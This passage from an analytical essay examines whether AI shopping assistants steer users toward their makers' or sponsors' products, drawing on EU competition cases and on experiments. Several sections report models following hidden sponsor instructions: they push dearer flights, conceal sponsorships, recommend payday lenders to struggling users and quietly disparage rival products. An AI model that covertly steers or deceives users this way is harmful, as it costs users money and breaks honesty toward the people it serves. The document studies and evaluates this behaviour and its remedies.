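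| The company treats its own service more favourably | Its hotels get a map, prices and a more prominent place | Possible to show, but harder when each user gets a different answer |

Google argued that there was no evidence of harm to competitors or users, and the Commission replied that the law doesn't require such evidence. The Commission also refused to rely on surveys about what users think a service is for, and looked instead at what the service does. A competitor's service counts as similar if it performs similar tasks, even if few users would treat it as a substitute. This approach removes most of the economic arguments that kept the Shopping case going for 15 years.

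The case was faster as a result. The decision came about 28 months after Google had to start obeying the rule on 7 March 2024. The Commission could also build on what it had learned since 2009, so a case against a new kind of product might take longer.

The fine is small, at about 0.13% of the yearly turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The law allowed up to 10%. According to figures in PPC Land's account, Google Search had 300 to 400 million signed-in monthly users in the EU in 2022, so the fine comes to €1.15 to €1.53 per user, or roughly €0.50 to €0.66 for each year of the breach. In the invented example of the suitcase assistant, even a fine that was certain to come would have had to exceed €3.32 per user a year.

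The penalty for ignoring the decision may worry Google more than the fine. Google had 60 days to comply, after which the Commission could impose payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. On Alphabet's 2025 figures this is about €49 million a day, so the maximum penalty would exceed the fine in ten days.

Google responded that the decision would hurt users. PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said the company would have to remove features such as instant hotel prices. In a survey of 5,000 European consumers that Google has cited, 60% said they had to search longer than before the DMA. The hotel-technology company Mirai found that hotels in the affected countries lost 30% of their clicks and 36% of their direct bookings, compared with hotels elsewhere.

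Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer, replies that the law never required Google to remove direct links to hotels, and that Google could have given competitors the same prominence instead. The figures can't settle this, because they measure only the effects of the changes Google chose to make. They are weak evidence, though, that people complain about losing a convenient box but rarely about bias in one.

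Google said in July that it was considering an appeal. The appeal it announced on 29 September is a different one, against orders to share search data and open Android to competing AI services, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* and Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

The decision makes no finding about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's results, or AI Mode, its conversational search. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and the Commission says talks will continue. A Frankfurt court has dismissed a surgeon's claim over an AI Overview. According to PPC Land, the court interpreted the term "separate product" narrowly and did not decide whether such summaries are simply part of a search engine.

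That question matters a great deal for assistants. In the July decision, the Commission treated a set of results as a separate service if Google had assembled it from chosen partners rather than by searching the web at large. Many assistants get their product listings this way, from merchants' feeds. But the ranking rule binds only services that the Commission has designated under the DMA. ChatGPT has been designated under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which doesn't bring it under the DMA.

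### From a results page to a single answer

In both the airline and the Google case, the companies that lost business could raise the alarm because they had data. New York Air watched its bookings disappear, Foundem compared its ranking on different search engines, and PriceRunner had years of records of visits from Google. A luggage brand has no such data if a new assistant leaves it out from the start. It may never learn how many people asked for a suitcase, so it can't tell steering from a lack of interest. It could still ask several assistants the same question and see which ones omit its products, much as Foundem compared search engines.

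A search page also preserves evidence of bias. Anyone who suspected Google of demoting a comparison site could click through to page four and find it there. When an assistant recommends three suitcases, the user can't see whether it ranked the others lower or never considered them.

The findings about position apply less well to AI assistants than they seem to. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, instructing the chatbot to persuade people changed their choices far more than the order of the books did. The DMA's rule on ranking might therefore miss much of the steering an assistant can do through wording.

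It is harder to say whether users would be as loyal to a biased assistant as they were to Google. Google had no equally good competitor, but the leading assistants do, so the market shares after 2017 are weak evidence about assistants. The travel agents' behaviour isn't much better evidence, because every large system they could have switched to was also biased. Neither case shows what users do when they know about the bias and have a good, unbiased alternative.

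The failed remedy is probably a better guide. Google changed the part of the page that the Commission could see but did not change its ranking systems. An assistant's maker could similarly delete a hidden instruction but keep a model that learned in training to prefer the maker's shop. The maker would also have more chances to escape enforcement, because makers replace their models far more often than Google rebuilt its shopping box. Even if an authority reaches a decision in 28 months, the model it investigated will probably be long out of use, and the maker can say that the new one is different.

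## How far assistants favour their makers and sponsors

Google's engineers built its shopping box deliberately, but an AI assistant can favour its maker's products without anyone having decided that it should, because language models pick up preferences in training. Researchers have therefore tested both what models prefer by default and what they do when a hidden instruction mentions a sponsor. Neither test can detect a company secretly telling its assistant to promote the company's own products, but the results show that doing so would take little effort.

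### When an assistant recommends an assistant

Every assistant's maker sells at least one product, the assistant itself. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank their own company and its competitors for tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning. They compared the rankings with benchmark scores to separate deserved praise from favouritism. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified. OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias.

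An assistant would reach that average if it ranked its maker's product correctly four times out of five and one place too high the fifth time. This bias is small, and it could partly reflect strengths that benchmarks miss. But such strengths are unlikely to explain it for all three companies, because one product can move up a ranking only if another moves down.

Even a small bias against competing assistants could affect switching. A user who suspects that an assistant is steering them may well ask it which other assistant to try. If it ranks its competitors too low, fewer users will learn of a better one.

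An older test, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), produced much larger numbers. It used prompts meant to provoke manipulative answers from 14 models, and other language models judged the results. One category, brand bias, covered any answer that made the chatbot's own company or products seem better, such as a Meta model favouring Meta's Llama in a ranking of chatbots. The judges found brand bias in 29% of answers on average, but in 64% of GPT-4's and only 1% of Mistral 7B's.

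Part of that gap may reflect real differences in quality. GPT-4 was among the best models of its time, so an answer that praised it could be accurate, while an honest ranking would seldom have put the small Mistral 7B first. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but they tested only the models' answers, which can't show whether any favouritism was deliberate. The models are now several generations old.

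Much of a model's preference for its maker may depend on a single line of text telling it which model it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* tested GPT-4o by giving it a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asking it to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each one. On ChatGPT's public website, it matched its own name with the pleasant words and Gemini's with the unpleasant ones 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's interface for developers, which lacks the website's hidden instructions, the figure was 53%, close to chance. Adding a line that told the model it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%, and a line that told it it was Gemini reversed the preference almost completely.

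The preference extended to the company behind the name. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google on 98% of the words when it was "ChatGPT", but on only 10% when it was "Gemini". The effect was much smaller in practical judgements. As "ChatGPT", the model rated a security product 5.74 on a seven-point scale if GPT powered it and 5.62 if Gemini did. A difference that small might change a close decision, but it would rarely lead someone to buy a bad product.

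Makers have an innocent reason to include the identity line, since users ask assistants what they are. An assistant could therefore lean slightly toward its maker without anyone intending it. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference.

### Famous brands and affiliated brands

Computer code is a better test of whether assistants favour ordinary affiliated products, because programs often rely on services from companies that also make models. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, began with a case in which one of them asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service instead. GPT-3.5, given the same request, just fixed the bug.

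Gemini's preference for Google may not be self-preferencing, because models from other companies showed it too when researchers gave seven models about 17,000 coding requests. In the speech-recognition tasks, 98.6% of the programs written by DeepSeek's model used Google's service, and the share across all seven models was about 79%. DeepSeek has no obvious stake in Google's sales, so the likelier cause is that the public code on which models train contains many examples that use Google. The same cause could explain Gemini's preference.

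To show that Gemini favours Google because Google made it, researchers would have to find that it favours Google more than other companies' models do. *LLM Whisperer* (2024) made a small comparison of this kind, with mixed results. Google's Gemma model seemed to favour Google's phones and search engine more than any of Meta's Llama models did. But when asked which language model to use, Gemma recommended one of Google's only 2.6% of the time, while the Llama models did so at least 7.8% of the time.

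A brand's fame may affect assistants' recommendations more than its ownership does. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models that had to choose among products with identical specifications recommended only the well-known brand. A challenger could beat it by adding authoritative claims to its product description, including invented clinical evidence. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues asked GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions on topics such as hotel chains and running shoes. GPT and Gemini markedly favoured American names, while DeepSeek was more balanced.

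A large American company with a famous house brand may therefore get an advantage from its competitors' assistants as well as its own. That is bad for a small luggage maker, but it isn't self-preferencing.

### What models do when told about a sponsor

Shopping agents tend to avoid advertised products when nobody has told them to favour anyone. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop from real Amazon listings and attached a "Sponsored" tag to some of them at random. Given no such instruction, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were less likely to buy a product that carried the tag.

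Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how assistants behave when the company running them has a deal with some of the sellers. They set up 23 models as booking assistants on a flight site, with hidden instructions that named a few randomly picked airlines as sponsors and nudged the assistant toward them. The user then asked for a flight to Mumbai. The assistant could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700.

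At the middle of each price range, the sponsored flight costs the user $750 more than the other. If the site earns a 10% commission on the sponsored flight and nothing on the other, it makes $135 when the user pays that extra $750.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The Shopifreaks newsletter article *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) said in June that "all but eight" did, which would be 15. Shopifreaks may have mixed up two results, because eight models in the April paper still did so when the user seemed poor.

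Wu and colleagues ran three further tests. In one, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the researchers checked whether the assistant would bring up a sponsored one anyway. In another, a student wanted help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services. In the last, a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short, very expensive loans. The table shows results for four well-known models. The averages in its first column of results come from a summary on the travel blog View from the Wing, *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*.

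| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when bringing up a sponsored flight | Advertised a study service | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 47% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–84% | 0% | At least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 39% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 100% | 25% | 0–1% |

No model did well on everything. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service but readily recommended payday lenders. Claude was the least likely of the four to recommend the expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it never disclosed the sponsorship. Good advice on one kind of purchase is therefore weak evidence that a model will give good advice on another.

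The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. The models steered users through what they recommended, how warmly they described it and what they left out. In about 95% of the cases where Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, an honest assistant should have done so at most half the time.

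Larger models weren't reliably better. They treated users much better than smaller models did in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

### Richer and poorer users

Wu and colleagues also varied how wealthy the users seemed. Some mentioned a job or circumstances that suggested wealth, and others seemed to be struggling financially. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the richer users and 48.6% of the poorer ones. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate for richer users rose by about 17 percentage points. The rate for poorer users fell by about nine points, though that average drop could be due to chance.

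Richer users got nothing for the extra $750 they were charged, even if they could afford it. Poorer users were sometimes shown the sponsored option more often. When a user had asked for a different airline, Llama 4 Maverick brought up the sponsored flight for 53% of poorer users and 31% of richer ones.

These results weaken the informed-minority argument, since the models treated users differently based on a few personal details, without being told to. But wealth isn't the same as care, so an assistant that overcharges rich users may overcharge some of its most attentive ones, and the maker would then lose the customers it most needs to keep. The experiment doesn't show whether models give better treatment to users who seem likely to check.

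### The objection that models only did as they were told

A reader of View from the Wing objected in a comment, "AI agents told to prioritize sponsored flights prioritize sponsored flights?" If the study shows only that software follows instructions, it doesn't show whether the software would favour sponsors without being told to.

Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same instruction recommended the sponsored flight anywhere from 28% to 83% of the time. In the payday lender test, the instruction was to promote the lenders when "necessary for the user's benefit". It is hard to see how a payday loan benefits someone already in financial trouble, so models that recommended one were arguably disobeying. Claude almost never recommended one, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that a model can follow sponsorship instructions and still refuse to promote something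 harmful.

When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time.

The objection does mean that the study is no evidence that any real company uses hidden instructions, since Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves. The study also concerned paid partners rather than affiliated products, and the company doing the steering was a booking site, which might run on another company's model. But the assistants' obedience is still a reason to worry about self-preferencing, because it means that a hidden instruction would probably work.

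View from the Wing also objects that the study treats the cheapest flight to Mumbai as the best, when the expensive one is sometimes better. The flights had comparable schedules, which answers part of this objection. But the sponsored flight was always more expensive, so some models may have taken the high price as a sign of quality. If so, part of the 83% or the 50% reflects poor judgement about flights rather than sponsorship. Such ordinary errors are fairly common. In the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small.

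### How easily a user can undo the steering

The effect was fragile. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on ten publicly downloadable models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then added a short request to the user's message, testing four versions of it.

| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
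|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open models that rule worked nearly as well without a table. Giving the model a criterion that the sponsored flight could not meet probably helped most.

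Suitcases are harder to compare than flights because a buyer who wants one that lasts can't just ask for the cheapest. A table with a durability column is only as good as the model's estimates of durability. The model in the flight experiment was also given both flights. If an assistant never searches the cheaper shop, its table will look neat and neutral but leave out the best suitcase.

Still, the users' requests worked better than an instruction from the company. When Maier and colleagues added an instruction to the hidden text to act only for the customer, GPT-4o's rate fell from 45% to 26%, whereas the user's request for a table cut it to zero. They conclude that teaching people to write such requests is the strongest remedy they measured, and they want schools to do it. They also expect price-comparison services to appear for AI advice, as happened with air fares.

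Both remedies require the user to suspect something first. A user who asks for a table protects only themselves, since the maker loses nothing by continuing to steer everyone else. The hidden instructions in this experiment did not account for such requests, but a maker could write instructions that do.

Neither remedy does much for the person in financial trouble, who probably isn't comparing lenders. The two OpenAI models recommended a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. (Maier and colleagues counted any mention of such a lender, including warnings, but estimate that this inflated the figures by less than 2%.)

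Their percentages also depend heavily on the method. Their first attempt found a sponsored-flight rate of only 4.7%, because the language model that judged the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict. After they fixed this, three judges read the same replies from the open models and put the rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. The choice of judge barely changed the measured effect of asking for a table, but it greatly changed the estimated share of replies that hid a sponsorship, which ranged across 5%, 33% and 34%. Claude's 100% in the earlier table therefore deserves some caution.

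One result suggests that how much the company stands to earn has little effect on models' steering. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. A company could therefore annoy its users with steering that earns it almost nothing, which wouldn't be worthwhile even if few of them left.

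### Advertising in ChatGPT

Companies now have more to gain from steering users than they did two years ago. Google began showing ads in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and had extended them to 11 more countries by December. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks the ads were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year, according to Maier and colleagues.

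These advertisements work differently from the hidden instructions in the flight experiment. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, from the advertising-industry body NAI, describes the early version in ChatGPT. Some users of the free service see advertisements in set places outside the main answer, labelled as sponsored. OpenAI had already made a similar distinction for merchants' fees.

If OpenAI keeps to that separation, its advertisements are closer to the ones beside Google's search results than to a booking assistant that quietly favours its partners. Users can see the label and discount the advertisement, but they can't see whether the advertising business influences the answer above it. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether a model's answer to a political question might depend on which party has paid, or on the biases of the model's corporate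 owners. It cites a review of 121 randomised trials which found that AI models change people's attitudes and behaviour about as well as humans do. This finding is a reason to worry about what a company could do with an assistant, but it isn't evidence that any company is doing it.

Labelled advertisements may reduce a maker's incentive to steer. A maker that already earns money from shopping questions gains only the extra revenue from hidden steering, so G in the earlier condition is smaller. But advertisements could also increase the incentive, because an answer that leaves the user undecided might make the advertisement below it more valuable, even if the answer never mentions the advertiser. A company that adjusted its answers to increase clicks could gradually come to give such answers without breaking its promise to keep advertisers out of them.

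NAI argues that companies have a reason to be careful, because people who start to wonder whether their questions affect what they are sold may get less out of the product. NAI represents an industry that wants chatbot advertising to succeed, but defenders of competition make the same argument about trust.

### Evidence of deliberate self-preferencing

There is very little evidence that companies deliberately make their assistants favour their own products. None of these studies caught one doing it.

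Dubash and Friedler come closest to showing that companies deliberately make assistants favour affiliated products, because they tested three leading companies and accounted for quality. But a bias of 0.2 positions is small enough to be a side effect of training or of a line that tells the model its name. In Zhang and colleagues' code experiments, a Google model replaced a free tool with Google's paid one, but other companies' models also favoured Google. Wu and colleagues studied deliberate steering, but they introduced it themselves.

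This isn't strong evidence that assistants don't favour their makers or sponsors, either. Most of these experiments tested models outside the finished products people use, and any steering may come from a company's private instructions to the model. Kran and colleagues note that they couldn't systematically test those instructions. Retailers whose assistants can sell the retailer's own brands, as Amazon's Rufus can, have the clearest motive to steer users.

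A convincing test would give Rufus and several independent assistants the same listings and check whether Rufus picks Amazon's brands more often. Allouah and colleagues have in effect measured one side of that comparison, since their agents never chose the Amazon Basics stapler. Researchers would have to repeat each question many times, because an assistant can answer the same request differently each time. A clear difference would show that Rufus favours Amazon, but to show that Amazon intended this, someone would need to find the instruction, or the sales target used in training.

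## Whether users notice

Assistants readily steer users when given a hidden instruction to do so, so it matters whether users notice. The fullest evidence comes from the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which measured whether people noticed the steering and whether they could name the favoured books. The experiment used sponsored books rather than the assistant maker's own products.

### The e-book experiment

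In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, priced between about $3 and $10. They expected to receive their choice. The software showed them books and marked a random fifth as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average, and people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

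The researchers split the participants into five groups of about 400. One group used an ordinary search page, which put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored:

- In the placement group, the chatbot put the sponsored book first and did nothing else to promote it.
- In the persuasion group, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to push the sponsored book.
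- In the labelled group, the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning beforehand that it would promote some books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- In the concealed group, the instruction also told the chatbot to keep users from noticing.

The chatbots ran on five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. The choice of model made no significant difference.

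Afterwards, all participants said in a survey whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then ticked the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of ticked books that were sponsored, and people who had noticed nothing scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Detection score, everyone |
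|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

In the persuasion group, most people chose a sponsored book, and more than three-quarters noticed no bias. Those who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. Detection therefore failed mainly because people didn't suspect bias, and complaints from those who did were worth taking seriously.

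About 11% of people in the search and placement groups also reported bias, but the books they ticked were not much more likely to be sponsored than books picked at random. Many of these people were probably suspicious in general, or annoyed by a poor suggestion. The 14.6% who noticed bias in the concealed group is not statistically distinguishable from this background rate. Because every group saw some promotion, the experiment can't show how many people would accuse a neutral assistant of bias.

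This weakens the informed-minority argument. In the earlier example, only about half of the 14.6% had to leave. But the detection score of 9.5% is a better estimate of how many really saw what was happening, and nearly four in five of them would have to leave.

Concealing the steering halved the sponsors' extra sales, from about 41 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance to 21. It also roughly halved the detection score, so if a maker's losses depend on how many users catch it, concealment made steering no more profitable relative to the risk. A maker that mainly fears journalists or regulators might still prefer to conceal it.

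### Why running down the alternatives worked

Salvi and colleagues also studied how the chatbots persuaded people. They listed eleven techniques, some that promote a book and some that belittle it, and used three language models to check the conversations for them.

In the persuasion group, chatbots used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books, but this praise didn't predict what people chose. The best predictor was caveats about the other books. Users were about 21 points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot attached a caveat to every other book and none to the sponsored one than when it treated all the books alike. The next best predictors were flat, dutiful descriptions of the other books, at 19 points, and telling users that the sponsored book suited their tastes, at 12.

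Part of the explanation is that nearly every conversation contained praise for the sponsored book, which left hardly any without it for comparison. Praise may therefore work better than the result suggests.

There is also a plausible psychological reason. Buyers expect sellers to praise their products and can discount the praise, but a caveat sounds candid. If an assistant says that a rival's suitcase is "decent, though some owners mention the zip", it seems to be doing its job, and the user would have to read the reviews of both suitcases to find out that owners of the house brand mention the zip too. A dull description is even harder to object to, because nothing in it is false or pushy.

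The chatbots in the concealed group behaved accordingly. They nearly stopped giving the other books noticeably flatter descriptions, but they kept about two-thirds of the difference in caveats. (The chatbots chose their own techniques as each conversation went along, so these are associations. A user who already liked the sponsored book may have drawn caveats about the others.)

### What people did when they found out

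After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

In the persuasion group, the share who kept their book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Twenty-six people, about one in six of those who had kept a book, gave it up, while five changed their minds the other way. The search group barely changed. The labelled group changed as much as the persuasion group, although its members had known all along that the chatbot was promoting some books. The labels apparently left out information that they later felt they should have had.

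Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, since most stood by their choice. But that was also a reasonable thing to do, because the sponsored books were picked at random and so were as good as any others. Someone who learns that an assistant passed over the same suitcase for €20 less has more reason to be angry. The participants also can't have cared much about the books, since about two-thirds of them preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average.

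Low stakes may have made people less alert than they would be when buying a suitcase or taking out a mortgage. The survey probably made them more alert, because it asked directly about bias, which shops don't normally do. The experiment covered a single session, and the whole study took about 11 minutes, so participants didn't have time to read the book and find out whether it disappointed them.

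It is also unclear how well the results apply to affiliated products. Participants could detect a sponsored book only from how the chatbot treated it, but a shopper may recognise a house brand by its name. That should make self-preferencing easier to suspect than a secret sponsorship, but the name doesn't help confirm it, since the house brand may deserve the recommendation. Every participant also had descriptions to read and compare, whereas a user who tells an agent to order a suitcase may see only the receipt.

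### When people know whom the assistant works for

An earlier experiment found much more detection, despite its title. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in the UK talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels. The assistant had a hidden instruction to favour one or the other. About 61% of participants said it had tried to influence them.

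They had several advantages over the e-book readers. The instructions explained that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They had only two books to compare and ten minutes to do it. People who correctly answered the questions about steering also earned £2. The assistant's favouritism was fairly obvious too. When it favoured *Kafka on the Shore*, it named that book more than 14 times in an average conversation and the other about nine times.

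The study had no neutral assistant for comparison, so some of the 61% who said yes might have done so whatever the assistant did. But 96% of the 61% also named the right book. Guessers would have been right only half the time, so at most about 7% of those who said yes could have been guessing.

Noticing the steering didn't protect participants much. Reversing the assistant's preference changed about 36% of choices overall, and the effect was still significant among those who had noticed. The purchase was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by following the assistant. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that detection disciplines an assistant's maker. If people who notice the steering often follow the recommendation anyway, the maker may keep both the sale and the customer.

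The two experiments are consistent if people are reasonably good at spotting a bias when they have a reason to look for it, but unlikely to become suspicious on their own. Most users of a general-purpose assistant are probably more like the e-book readers, because the assistant seems to act on their behalf.

### From search advertisements to chatbot advertisements

People had trouble recognizing advertisements long before chatbots. Early search engines didn't clearly separate paid from unpaid results, and in 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission sent them guidance on distinguishing the two. Salvi and colleagues cite a 2018 study of search engine advertising disclosure, by Dirk Lewandowski and colleagues, as evidence that many users still struggled to identify labeled advertisements.

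Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz found something similar when they tested manipulative web designs that pushed people to sign up for a dubious service. Mildly manipulative versions more than doubled sign-ups and often went unnoticed, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. This older work is about web pages, where an advertisement or a trick button occupies its own place on the screen, which users can learn to skip. With an assistant, the same sentence can be both a recommendation and a sales pitch, so users may have no separate part to skip.

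*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to test advertisements written into a chatbot's answers. The researchers had 179 people use either a chatbot that worked product mentions into its answers or a version without advertisements. Between two-thirds and seven-eighths of those who got advertisements noticed products or brands, but many didn't think of them as advertising. Several thought the links were references. One participant assumed that the chatbot had named LinkedIn and Coursera because they were popular and trustworthy.

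A teacher who asked for help with a cover letter got one that praised the design service Canva, an advertisement that would have gone out under the teacher's own name.

People who used GPT-4o, the more capable of the two models, rated it as more credible and helpful when its answers contained unlabelled advertisements than when they contained none. Trust fell when answers carried a "Sponsored" label, but about half of the people shown the label did not notice it. Only a handful clicked on it, while more asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. Users who ask an assistant whether it is steering them are relying on that same assistant for the answer.

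*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a company that adjusts its chatbot's answers to please users will tend to make its advertisements less noticeable, even if it doesn't mean to deceive anybody. The study showed people pairs of chatbot answers that contained the same advertisement in different places, and collected 18,576 judgements. People generally liked the positions that made an advertisement easier to see less than the others. When the advertisement carried a label, they preferred it nearer the end of the answer. The study asked people to look at advertisements, so it can't show how many they would have noticed unprompted.

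### What labels and warnings change

In the e-book experiment, a warning combined with labels raised the share of people who noticed bias from 22.3% to 39.9%, but it lowered sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Oddly, 60% of the people who knew the chatbot would promote certain books reported no bias. Some may have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels told people which books were sponsored but didn't help them see the chatbot's arguments as a sales pitch.

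A political experiment supports that explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy while concealing its aim. The chatbot was identical for everyone, but people saw different notices:

| What participants saw | Average shift toward the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
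| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and actual instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label failed even though 98% of those who saw it remembered it. Nearly everyone in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the label gave them no new information. People who saw the full notice learned what the chatbot was trying to do and that it had orders to hide this. The notice halved the persuasion and left people noticeably more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. They also wanted harsher penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

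Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The experiment suggests that this rule will do little against steering. For an assistant that recommends suitcases, the equivalent of the full notice would be a statement that its maker told it to recommend the maker's own brand and not to say so. A maker that hides such an instruction won't disclose it voluntarily, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these notices to be binding and open to audit. The result also may not carry over from politics to shopping, where people may mind persuasion less.

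Another approach is to have separate software warn users. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried ten manipulations. In one, the chatbot called a hotel "a boutique gem" and described a nearby competitor in a single plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had worse ratings, which participants could check with one click. They could flag any message that seemed manipulative.

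Four out of five participants never flagged a manipulative message. Two groups had read a briefing on manipulation beforehand, and two had an animated dog on the screen that barked when a second AI system detected something suspicious. None of this help significantly increased flagging. People who had read the briefing flagged about 10% of the manipulations, compared with 4% in the group without help, but with only 30 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

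The dog still changed what people did. When people could dismiss its warning, they followed 54% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 72% in the group without help. Four of the 30 chose the worse hotel, compared with 15 of 30 in the group without help. When people had to type a reply to the dog before continuing, the benefit was smaller and no longer significant.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that people can resist steering without consciously recognising it. That may be so, but a simpler possibility is that people saw no point in flagging messages the dog had already barked at. The dog also barked at about four of the 18 messages that weren't meant to be manipulative, so it may have made people warier of the chatbot in general. Participants also had no real money at stake.

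Even if such warnings work, they affect an assistant's maker differently from switching. If a user heeds the warning and books the other hotel, the maker loses one sale, which reduces the gain from steering (G in the earlier inequality), but the user may keep using the assistant. The same limitation applies to the requests that Maier and colleagues tested, such as asking for the cheapest acceptable flight.

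People who notice manipulation may also blame the wrong party. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people manipulative and neutral chatbot answers side by side. Participants readily picked out apparent commercial agendas, but often accepted flattery and wordiness as normal chatbot behaviour. People who think all chatbots behave this way have no reason to try a different one. Some participants recognised a manipulation but liked the answer anyway because it was comforting or convenient. When asked who was responsible, some named the company, while others named the model or its users.

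### Learning from one's own purchases

The Paris experiment gives some reason to doubt that regular shoppers will eventually notice just because each purchase gives them another chance. If everyone in a group had had the same independent chance of noticing each manipulation, the flagging rates imply that about 40% of participants would have flagged at least one of the ten, but only 20% did. A few alert people did much of the flagging, and repetition helped the others less than one would expect.

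A patient user could keep records instead. Suppose a neutral assistant would recommend its maker's own products in 20% of cases, because they are the best choice that often, and a steering assistant does so in 25%. The user sends requests to both assistants and compares the two rates. The number of requests needed for each assistant is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

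where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the assistants are equally fair (5% significance). The 0.84 gives the user an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real (80% power). With rates of 25% and 20%, the result is about 1,090 requests per assistant.

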